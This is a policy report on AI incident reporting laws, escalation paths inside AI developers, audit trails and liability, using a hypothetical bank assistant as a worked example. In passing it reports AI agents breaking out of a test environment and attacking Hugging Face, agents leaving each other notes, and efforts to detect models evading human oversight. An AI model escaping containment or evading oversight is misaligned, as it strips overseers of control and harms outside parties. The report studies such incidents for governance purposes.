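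At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and other problems. It also started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting, so a company that ignored the warning would risk the White House's anger but would not break any general duty to report.

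Only Congress could turn the warning into a nationwide legal duty like those the states have. Merken and Scarcella describe a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". Unlike the state laws, it would generally require reports even when no one had been injured. A separate Senate proposal would let the Commerce Department demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Neither had become law by early December.

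Britain has no general duty either. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in the country's AI regulation.

### Overlapping rules, small firms and understaffed agencies

From January, a developer whose model causes a critical safety incident may have to report it to California, New York, Illinois and the EU's AI Office. Pozza, Scott and White, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, call New York's deadline a marked departure from California's. The White House has objected to separate state laws and ordered the Justice Department to challenge some of them in court.

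The added burden of reporting to both California and New York looks small. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two states use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical safety frameworks, the documents in which large developers explain how they manage such risks. A developer that meets New York's 72-hour limit can send much the same report to California well before its deadline. Both states also let their offices accept a federal reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict, though New York would still require a copy of each report. No such federal rule exists yet.

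Duplicate reporting in the US and the EU is harder to remove because the definitions differ so much. A company could put all the facts on a single form, but its lawyers would still have to decide separately whether each law applied.

The state laws mostly leave out small firms because they apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, which costs far more than most small firms could afford. A frontier developer with revenue below $500 million must report incidents but faces no fine for failing to. In New York, only large developers must register with the state and help pay for their supervision. The burden on small firms will come mainly from Article 73, which applies even to a five-person company if it sells a high-risk system. Filling in the form would take such a company a few hours, but monitoring the system well enough to detect a reportable incident would take much more work.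 Even large companies cannot rely on automated monitoring alone. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38 percent of incidents.

A reporting duty that exempts small firms can also miss serious incidents. In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that openly available models running on local computers could power a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine, and that the worm could adapt its strategy as it spread. Matias and Zhang give this as a reason to extend reporting beyond frontier models. They add that by early 2026 people had deployed hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and that half of the agents people downloaded could operate in unconstrained environments. California encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful models. Requiring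 every user of an agent tool to file reports would be unworkable. A channel open to anyone, such as the ones the two states provide, is a more realistic way to learn of these cases, provided the state accepts reports about models below the threshold.

Government needs staff to read the reports it receives. New York's office announced its first full-time hire in September, little more than three months before the law was due to take effect (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). In November, the state attorney general set up a separate unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, 2026, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*). Fees from large developers should help pay for more staff.

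Under the present definitions, so few incidents qualify that a handful of people could probably keep up with the reports. If lawmakers add near misses, as GovAI recommends, the number could grow quickly, and some reports would take months to check. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying a single incident and still had to delegate much of the reading to a model. GovAI also wants governments to specify what data developers must preserve, require independent investigations of serious cases and check that companies have fixed what went wrong. Each of these measures would make the reports more valuable but would require engineers whom the developers are also trying to hire. A government could start by requiring brief notices of near misses and full investigations of only the worst, but it would need someone experienced enough to identify the worst from a short paragraph.

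## The case for escalation paths that end with a named executive

A state office usually receives a report days or weeks after the event, and the official who reads it cannot shut the system down. Supporters of escalation paths focus on the hours when someone inside the company has seen a warning and the system is still running. In their view, records and reports change nothing unless a person who can stop the work has to look at the evidence and decide whether to do so.

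Warnings often get lost even when nobody hides them. An on-call engineer asks whether the service is working, a researcher asks whether the results are still valid, and a manager with a launch date asks whether the matter can wait until Monday. Each may answer their own question sensibly while the company ignores a serious danger, because nobody is responsible for combining the answers. At OpenAI in June 2026, the responders had the facts but the leaders in charge of incident response did not, so a better log would not have helped.

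Junior staff also face lopsided incentives. An engineer who stops a test unnecessarily is blamed for wasting a week of expensive computing. If stopping the test prevents a disaster, few people notice. An executive who answers for both the budget and the damage has more reason to weigh one against the other. Naming one person also helps, because members of a committee can each assume that someone else has read the file.

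### What makes a path binding

A rule that staff should "escalate serious concerns to leadership" binds nobody, because staff can decide that a concern isn't serious and no particular leader has to reply. The table shows a stricter rule for the bank with the mortgage assistant.

| Part | The bank's rule | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable trigger | More than 5 unsuitable recommendations in the last 1,000 conversations | Staff argue about whether the problem is serious |
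| Severity scale | Level 1 below the trigger, level 2 above it, level 3 above 20 in 1,000 | Executives receive every alert and stop reading them |
| Time limit | One hour at level 3 | The alert waits for the monthly risk meeting |
| Named recipient and deputy | Chief risk officer, then head of compliance | The alert waits for someone on holiday |
| Default | After an hour without a decision, the assistant stops recommending products | Silence means carry on |
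| Signed decision | The decision, the evidence seen, the reasons and any objections | Nobody can tell later who let the assistant continue |
| Second route | Any employee may write to the chair of the board's risk committee | A manager can block the alert |

The bank should set the trigger before release, when nobody yet has a sales campaign to protect. Someone outside the lending department should do the counting, because the head of lending could otherwise avoid the trigger of 5 by redefining "unsuitable".

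The default doesn't have to be a complete shutdown. The hospital could tell its doctors to write their own notes, but a nurse would have to take over before anyone turned off a system that adjusts a patient's ventilator.

### From an alert to a signed decision

Suppose a faulty update reaches the bank's assistant overnight. At 09:40 on Tuesday, the monitor finds 24 unsuitable recommendations in the last 1,000 conversations, which took place over 40 minutes. This triggers a level 3 alert, which pages the on-call engineer and the chief risk officer. The engineer reads ten of the flagged recommendations and confirms that they are unsuitable.

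The chief risk officer is on a plane. At 10:10 the system pages the head of compliance, who is in a meeting with her phone switched off. By 10:40, when the hour runs out, 36 more people have received unsuitable advice. The assistant then stops recommending products and gives customers an adviser's phone number instead.

The head of compliance sees the alert at 10:55. The head of lending wants to restart the assistant at once, with a warning under each answer. The head of compliance reads several of the conversations and the engineer's note about the update, and signs a decision at 11:30. The assistant will stay off until engineers have reversed the update and run 1,000 test conversations with no more than two unsuitable answers. Staff will phone the 60 affected customers. Her entry records the head of lending's proposal and states that she rejected it because customers tend to ignore warnings.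 The assistant passes the tests at 16:00, and she signs a second entry to restart it.

If the default is removed and the rest of the rule stays in place, the same pages go out. The head of compliance sees hers at 10:55, but nothing has stopped and nobody is waiting for her, so she leaves the decision to the chief risk officer, who doesn't read the page until 09:00 on Wednesday. By then, at the same hourly rate, about 800 more customers have received unsuitable advice since 10:40 on Tuesday. The engineer sent the alert on time and both executives received it, but nobody made a decision, so in practice the rule only notified them.

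When the system stops by default, the head of lending has to find an executive willing to sign for a restart, rather than the engineer having to find one willing to order a stop.

It also causes unnecessary stops. If p is the chance that an alert is genuine, H is the harm per hour when it is, and C is the hourly cost of stopping, an automatic stop is worthwhile on average when:

pH > C

If each of the 36 customers an hour would lose $5,000, H is $180,000. If the bank loses $3,000 of business for each hour the assistant is off, the default saves money on average as long as more than one alert in 60 is genuine. If only two customers an hour would lose $5,000 each, almost one alert in three would have to be genuine. A company therefore has good reason to reserve the automatic stop for the top of its severity scale.

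### What three developers have published

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. Every three to six months, staff experts write a Risk Report on the catastrophic dangers of the company's models, and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release to allow. The policy does not specify what happens if they disagree.

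The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that appoints directors, normally receive the report and the decision afterwards. They must approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. In April 2026, Anthropic also gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

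Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of staff first reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and may decide without the group, which the framework says cannot "filibuster". *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* pointed out that the framework does not name the members, so outsiders cannot judge how independent they are.

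OpenAI's board can reverse a decision. The chair of its Safety and Security Committee, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring. This is some of the best public evidence that an escalation path can slow a release.

Such a path also needs people to prepare the evidence. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a *Financial Times* report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

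Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, staff write a response plan when tests suggest that a model is approaching a dangerous level of capability. Internal councils, such as the company's AGI Safety Council, review and approve the plan, which may pause development or release. The framework does not name an executive who must decide.

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
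|---|---|---|---|
| Who recommends | Staff experts | Safety Advisory Group | Staff who write the response plan |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or designate | Internal councils |
| What reaches the board | Risk Reports, decisions, internal criticism and quarterly updates on alleged breaches | Information on the process, and any reports its committee requires | No stated reporting duty |
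| Who may overrule | Board and Trust must approve when the case depends on competitors' risks | Board may reverse any decision | No stated power outside the councils |
| How the company records departures | Later Risk Reports, records of investigations and a roughly annual outside review | Internal tracking and investigation of breaches | Periodic review by the AGI Safety Council |

Anthropic has the most detailed rules on recording departures from policy. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, arguing that this would prevent rushed work. The extension may well have been right, but it shows that a company can respond to a recorded breach by relaxing the rule.

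These documents mainly govern decisions about training and releasing models, which can take weeks, but staff need an answer within minutes if an agent is breaking out of its test environment. OpenAI's framework has a fast track for urgent risks, but no time limit. The 30-minute rule the company adopted after the July incident is much closer to the bank's.

In November, OpenAI added a central system for stopping models in its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, it halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, and also stops output if the system itself fails. Olivier (2026), in *Après les dérapages de ses IA, OpenAI veut pouvoir les arrêter*, linked the system to an earlier alert that had not led to the expected stop. But the 35 seconds start with the decision, and on 27 June the on-call staff had advised against stopping, so a faster switch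 would have made no difference. The automatic stop for unanswered alerts, which OpenAI was still developing in August, is more relevant.

Companies can also change a trigger as a model approaches it. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires safeguards both during development and before release for any model with "Critical" capability, and the company said then that it expected to update the framework before a model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that Astra, a forthcoming model, might have reached it in cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported the same day that the company was rewriting the framework. By 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* had confirmed the Critical rating.

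Rewriting the rule did not necessarily weaken protection. Constantin reported that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent to its computing costs. But the people rewriting the rule knew which model it would affect first.

### Anthropic's withdrawn commitment to pause

Anthropic once made the kind of promise that supporters of binding paths want. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of the policy, in September 2023, set capability levels and the protections each required. If Anthropic could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level, it would pause development and deployment. This commitment had a trigger and a default response, and the company kept it through version 2.2.

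That version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* already allowed some leeway. If a model needed the next set of safeguards and Anthropic could not provide them immediately, the policy required prompt action to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level, and Anthropic itself judged what was acceptable.

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 of its policy, which removed the unilateral commitment. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It says the company "cannot commit to following" the industry recommendations "unilaterally".

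Anthropic's reason is a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. The world might then be less safe than if nobody had paused. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

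Anthropic still makes two promises to delay, both about models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

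Neither promise applies if several developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is when commercial pressure is greatest and a promise to stop would matter most. Anthropic also has to judge for itself whether either condition holds, and admits that it will often lack the information to do so. If every developer made its caution depend on everyone else's in this way, all of them could keep going while sincerely wishing to stop.

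OpenAI's framework has a similar exception, which lets the company adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a comparably dangerous model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, conclude that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its own protections stronger than the other developer's.

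In Anthropic's defence, a promise that managers expect to break is of little use, and the new policy has strengths. Named people must give reasons, and the company publishes those reasons with redactions. When the argument for continuing depends on competitors, the board and the Trust must approve it. Compared with the bank's arrangement, Anthropic still requires a signature but has removed most of the default.

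The old promise was also weaker than it looked, because the company could always amend it. Under the current policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026, most with minor changes.

Anthropic has since shown that it can stop without such a promise. Johnson (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, that the company had postponed a release for six weeks and restricted employees' use of a frontier model while it improved its protections. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that its filters against misuse did not yet meet the standard that more capable models require, and that the delay could last longer. This was a costly decision by someone with the authority to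 make it, but a different chief executive, or the same one in a worse quarter, could have decided otherwise.

Amodei's position suggests he sees limits to voluntary restraint. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants legislation to slow it down. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal body could have the power to decide when a pause in training is warranted. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), a frequent critic, credits Anthropic with a relatively strong safety culture but considers it inadequate. A law could at least keep a rule in force after following it becomes expensive for the company that wrote it.

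### What the law adds

Existing law goes only part of the way. Under the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, signatories, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, must allocate responsibility for systemic risk across the company. They can meet the requirement by assigning four jobs:

- A committee of the board, or another independent body, oversees how the company manages the risks.
- Executives who run activities such as research and product development own the risks that these create, including the response to serious incidents.
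- Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors that work and must not run research or products.
- A head of internal audit, or someone similar, gives the board independent assurance that the system works.

This separation stops a head of product from being the only person to check the product. Signatories also commit to proceeding with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. That resembles the default Anthropic dropped from its policy, although each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code does not set a deadline for answering an internal alert or require work to stop if nobody answers.

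California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to publish a safety framework that covers its internal governance, and the developer faces a penalty if it does not follow that framework. A company that wrote the bank's one-hour rule into its framework would make the rule enforceable, but it could remove the rule later as long as it published the change and a justification within 30 days. The penalty also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep frameworks vague. Anthropic says it deals with SB 53's requirements in documents separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, so a breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the law.

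SB 53 also requires a second route around an obstructive manager. Every large frontier developer must have a process for certain employees to report anonymously that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law's rules on frontier AI. The company must update the employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused in the report.

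The quarterly briefing makes it harder for directors to claim they never knew. But it is a notice in the sense of the bank example, because the directors do not have to decide anything and no work stops while they consider the matter. The process also covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer in another department who came across a problem might not qualify. Someone who had seen agents leaving each other notes in May 2026 might have struggled to describe this as a specific and substantial danger.

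Anthropic's internal channel is broader in some respects. Any member of staff may report a possible breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy, anonymously or by name. They can choose between recipients, at least one of whom is an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, the recipients must include a board member. Anthropic must promptly notify the board of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. It also promises not to use non-disparagement clauses (agreements not to criticise a company) to stop staff from raising safety concerns publicly.

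Employees who distrust every internal route can report outside the company. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from retaliating against the same group of employees for taking such concerns to the state attorney general or a federal authority. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened an encrypted online tool through which people with a professional connection to a developer can report suspected breaches of the AI Act. They can report in any official EU language, receive updates and answer follow-up questions, all without giving their names. The EU's general whistleblower protections have covered breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but they may be little help to an engineer in San Francisco whose employer and contract are American.

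An outside report can give an official a reason to request particular records, though it cannot stop a test that is already running. A manager who knows that staff can report externally also has less to gain by blocking an alert.

### Internal audit and the three lines

Someone also has to check that the path works before a serious alert arrives. Large companies commonly divide this work using the Institute of Internal Auditors' three lines model. At the bank, the first line is the lending staff and engineers who run the assistant and manage its risks. The second line is the chief risk officer's department, which sets limits and challenges the first line. The third line is internal audit, which examines the other two and reports to the board.

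Schuett (2023), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, applied the model to AI companies. Research and product teams would form the first line, specialists in areas such as risk and compliance the second, and an internal audit team the third. Schuett argued that this could expose risks that no team was managing, improve how companies manage other risks, and help boards supervise executives. The Code's four jobs follow much the same pattern.

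Schuett's *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) focuses on the third line, internal audit. Without it, directors learn about risk mostly from the executives they are supposed to supervise. An audit team that answers to the board could give directors a more accurate picture and also receive reports from whistleblowers.

At the bank, auditors might draw 30 alerts at random from the past year. For each, they would check when the system paged the executive, whether the default took effect on time, and whether anyone signed a decision. If staff had mishandled 10 percent of all alerts, the sample would have about a 96 percent chance (1 - 0.9^30) of including at least one of them. The auditors could also send a realistic test alert at three in the morning and see who answered.

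Anthropic's policy provides for regular internal reviews and a roughly annual review by an outside party. The outside review covers whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its decisions were good. An auditor limited to that question could confirm that the assistant had stopped when the hour ran out and that the head of compliance had signed the decision to restart it, but could not criticise her for restarting it too soon.

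Schuett acknowledges that internal audit slows work down, that senior managers can capture it, and that it depends on auditors who can recognise bad practices. Such auditors are hard to find in AI, where few people can assess a developer's safety tests and most of those who can already work for developers.

Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in *Changing banking for good* (2013) that the three lines of defence had given banks a false sense of security before the financial crisis. The banks had risk, compliance and audit officers, but these officers often lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money.

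## The case that these mechanisms document harm without preventing it

Sceptics expect AI companies to develop the same false sense of security that Britain's banks had. They accept that logs, reports and signed decisions may be accurate, but argue that a company can produce all of them and change little about how it operates. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though OpenAI had logged their activity, received two alerts and repaired a flaw.

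### How checking becomes a ritual

Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, made the best-known version of this argument in *The Audit Society* (1997). British governments had spent more than a decade extending audits to hospitals, schools and universities. Power argued that much of this checking had become a ritual that reassured people but gave them little information about the work itself.

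The bank with the mortgage assistant shows how this could happen. An auditor can't easily judge whether thousands of pieces of mortgage advice were any good, but can much more easily check whether the bank has a policy on advice and whether someone signed the quarterly review. So the auditor examines the bank's system of control instead of the advice. The bank learns what auditors look for and adds forms, and staff to complete them, to supply it. The auditor finds no problems and the regulator relaxes, although nobody has read the conversations. If the assistant later harms a customer, people blame that audit and usually respond by requiring more auditing.

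Power described two ways for an audit to fail. In what he called decoupling, a compliance team deals with the auditors while everyone else works as before. In colonisation, the audit changes what the people doing the work are trying to achieve. For example, the bank's engineers might tune the assistant to do well on the auditor's 200 test questions at the expense of the questions customers ask.

Power (2019), in *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society*, asks why organisations keep extending their audit trails even when their own staff think the resulting accounts are distorted. He argues that people who produce such records every day come to treat them as the facts, and then apply the same habit to new areas of work without anyone requiring it. For example, an engineer who once saw a waiver form as a crude summary of a risk may, after a year of filling in such forms, feel that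 completing one has dealt with the risk.

Power does not conclude that audit trails are harmful in themselves. Records can also draw attention to a value that an organisation would otherwise neglect. He cites the accounting scholar Anthony Hopwood, who observed that the cost of patient care was only an economists' idea until accounting made it something hospitals could act on. Similarly, a hospital can't do much about doctors who approve AI-drafted notes without reading them until someone counts how often it happens.

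In *There is no such thing as audit society* (2007), Maltby objected that Power's original thesis treated very different practices as a single thing called audit. In *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (2024), Power discussed three other criticisms of the thesis: its focus on Britain, its lack of an underlying mechanism, and its choice of cases. His 2019 model is meant to supply the mechanism. The choice of cases matters more here, because a collection of audits that went wrong can show how audits fail but not how often. Separate evidence is needed to show whether AI audits fail in the same way.

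### New York City's law on hiring algorithms

Some of the best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023. It covers employers that use certain automated tools to choose whom to hire or promote. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists their three main duties: commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of the results online, and notify candidates.

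The audits report impact ratios, which divide each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Under a rule of thumb in federal discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination and warrants a closer look, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

Wright and colleagues (2024) tested the law in *Null Compliance* a few months after it took effect. They drew 391 employers at random from a list made up largely of companies that had hired Cornell University graduates. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for the documents as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer's website and its pages on two job sites. They found 18 audits and 13 notices, including 14 audits and 12 notices among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city.

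The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. It would therefore be wrong to conclude that about 95 percent of these employers broke the law. Two employers could rank applicants with identical software and only one of them would need an audit. Each employer decides for itself whether the law covers how it uses the tool.

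A missing audit could therefore mean that the employer had no such tool, considered its tool exempt, had never heard of the law, was still looking for an auditor, or had received a bad result and decided not to publish it. The students might also have missed some notices, since employers may send them by email or post and the students did not apply for any jobs. Outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot identify those that don't, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". The researchers wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

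The published results look suspiciously good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios were below 0.8, but people in the audit industry interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several audit firms also had clients that paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Wright and colleagues point out that withholding an audit may be cheaper than posting it. The city's top fine of $1,500 a day adds up to $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case could cost far more, and a published ratio of 0.7 would give the plaintiff evidence.

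Supporters of audits can fairly reply that this law was badly designed. The researchers blame the discretion it gives employers. They would extend the law to any tool that scores or ranks applicants, however the employer claims to use the score, put all the audits in one public repository, and consider a minimum ratio. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the rules left auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

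Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller audited the city agency responsible and published the results in December 2025. According to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 possible breaches, where the agency had found one. The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the agency had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI. Wright and colleagues had noted that enforcement depended on complaints, and applicants who don't know that software rejected them would not know to complain.

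A clearer trigger and a more active agency would have produced many more audits, but the law still would not have required an employer with a ratio of 0.5 to stop using its tool. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city. Nobody knows whether applicants were treated more fairly as a result, since the law doesn't require employers to measure the bias of human recruiters.

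### What companies do after a recorded incident

Incident databases can also be used to test whether companies act once a failure is public. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) examined 962 incidents in the AI Incident Database. The database's editors had begun tagging reports that contained an official response from the developer or deployer, hoping to collect technical lessons. By March 2025 they had tagged 163 reports, but only five were official statements that a company had volunteered. Most of the others were quotations that journalists or regulators had obtained, or reactions from people who bore no responsibility, such as victims' parents.

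Even the five contained too little technical detail for another developer to learn from. After Microsoft's chatbot Tay started posting racist messages in 2016, for example, a company vice president published a blog post about learning from the episode, but it did not explain what Microsoft would do differently.

Richards and colleagues also conclude that knowing who is responsible does not make a response more likely. Cases in which one organisation both built and ran the system made up 45 percent of all incidents but only 33 percent of those with tagged responses. This comparison is weaker than it looks because few of the tags mark responses from the organisations at fault. Anonymous deepfakes, for example, have a high rate of tagged responses because parents and politicians protested about them, even though the people responsible did not respond.

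Among the incidents that drew a response, the researchers found seven in which a company had harmed users of its own system. In three of them, authorities held the company to account, partly under existing trading and data laws. In most of the others, users got little more than a statement or the temporary removal of a feature. Seven cases can't establish a general rule, but a larger study suggests a similar pattern.

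Xiao, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *What Comes After Harm?*, classified the responses to 1,060 incidents in the AIAAIC collection. An incident could lead to several types of response or none.

| What followed | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| A statement from the company or user responsible | 51% |
| An investigation | 34% |
| A fine, criminal charge, dismissal or other penalty | 11% |
| A change to the system's design or development | 11% |
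| Compensation | 6% |
| Permanent withdrawal of a product or feature | 4% |

A language model did most of the classification and matched human coders on 87 percent of a test sample. The collection is also based mainly on news reports, so it misses design changes that companies made quietly, and the true share of incidents that led to one is probably higher. Penalties are harder to miss because regulators or other public bodies helped impose them in 101 of the 114 incidents that led to a penalty.

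These studies examined the effects of publicity and did not directly test protected audit trails or confidential exchanges between companies. They still give reason to doubt that exposure alone will make companies change. Most companies that responded issued a statement, and penalties nearly always required someone with legal power to impose them.

### Cost, and who can afford it

Other sceptics think the mechanisms do change behaviour, but for the worse. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm invests in startups, argued in *The Little Tech Agenda* (2024) that bad government policy had become the greatest threat to young technology companies. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of stoking fear to get rules that would hurt startups.

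Simple arithmetic supports part of their case. Suppose logging, monitoring and round-the-clock escalation cost any company at least $500,000 a year. That minimum is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $1 billion, and 10 percent for one with sales of $5 million. Delay also affects users. If the paperwork holds up the hospital's note-drafting assistant for six months, doctors have to type their own notes during that time.

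The best evidence comes from the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which took effect in 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store and estimated that the law drove out about a third of the available apps and halved the number of new ones. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites used 15 percent fewer outside technology suppliers for EU visitors in the week after enforcement began. The websites were more likely to keep the largest suppliers, so concentration among suppliers rose by 17 percent, although most of this effect had faded by the end of the year.

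The GDPR applies to almost anyone who handles personal data, including a student who writes an app at home. The incident laws in California and New York mostly leave out small firms, so the GDPR results are a poor guide to the effects of those laws. They are more relevant to the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems, which will also cover very small companies. The objection is strong for those rules, and it supports simpler duties or shared monitoring services for small firms, but it doesn't justify excusing OpenAI from reporting a break-in.

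### Approval, inspectors and liability

Other sceptics would accept the cost if the rules stopped dangerous systems in time, but they object that the mechanisms mostly operate after something has gone wrong and leave the company to decide what happens next. Three proposals in the US Congress would give government more power over that decision. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer, each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

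Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, although most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. None of the three had become law by early December.

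Approval before release would not have prevented the July incident, because the agents escaped during an internal test. Government evaluators inside the company might have prevented it if they had seen the 27 June alert and had the authority to stop the run. Liability might have made OpenAI more careful about resuming tests on 7 July, but only if its managers had thought an attack on another company was likely enough to worry about.

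Each alternative also depends on the records and reports that the sceptics criticise. The most famous success of approval before release involved thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety, partly because a doctor's letter in the *British Medical Journal* had described nerve damage in patients who took it. The letter, in effect an incident report, helped keep the drug off the American market because Kelsey had the power to refuse approval.

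Liability depends even more on records, because victims have to prove what happened. Suppose a precaution would cut the chance of a $100 million accident from 2 percent to 1 percent, preventing $1 million of harm on average. If victims could prove their case only one time in four, the precaution would save the developer just $250,000, and a developer that looked only at its own costs would spend no more than that on it. A good audit trail makes proof more likely and so strengthens the incentive to take precautions.

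Even with perfect records, liability would not give companies enough reason to prevent the largest harms. A startup with $10 million in assets can't pay for a $100 million accident. A precaution that cut the chance of that accident by one percentage point would reduce expected harm by $1 million but save the startup at most $100,000. As a partial remedy, law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages for smaller harms that reveal a risk of a disaster too big to insure. A court would need detailed evidence about the smaller accident to know how close it had come to the larger one.

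The sceptics are therefore wrong to treat records and reports as a distraction from stronger measures, but their objection about power still holds. A company can keep excellent logs, report every incident on time and name the responsible executive, who can still choose to continue. An escalation path with an automatic stop, like the bank's, partly answers this objection. But the bank wrote that rule, and unless a regulator can object, its board may repeal it the week before a big launch.

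## Whether records can show what caused a harm

A regulator that can block a model, or a court that can award damages, still has to establish what caused a harm. An audit trail alone shows only the order of events. Suppose the bank's trail shows that version 7 of its mortgage assistant went live on 6 March and that a customer received unsuitable advice on 20 March. Version 6 might have given the same advice, so the trail doesn't establish that the update was the cause.

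Investigators have to distinguish between what happened, what caused the harm and who is responsible. Good records can often establish what happened. The cause is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened if one thing had been different, and records don't cover events that never took place. Responsibility also depends on what people knew, what their jobs required and what they could have done.

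### The death in Tempe

One investigation outside the AI companies covered all three. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The NTSB, the US accident investigator, used data from the car to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

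| Seconds before impact | How the system classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary, not in the car's path |
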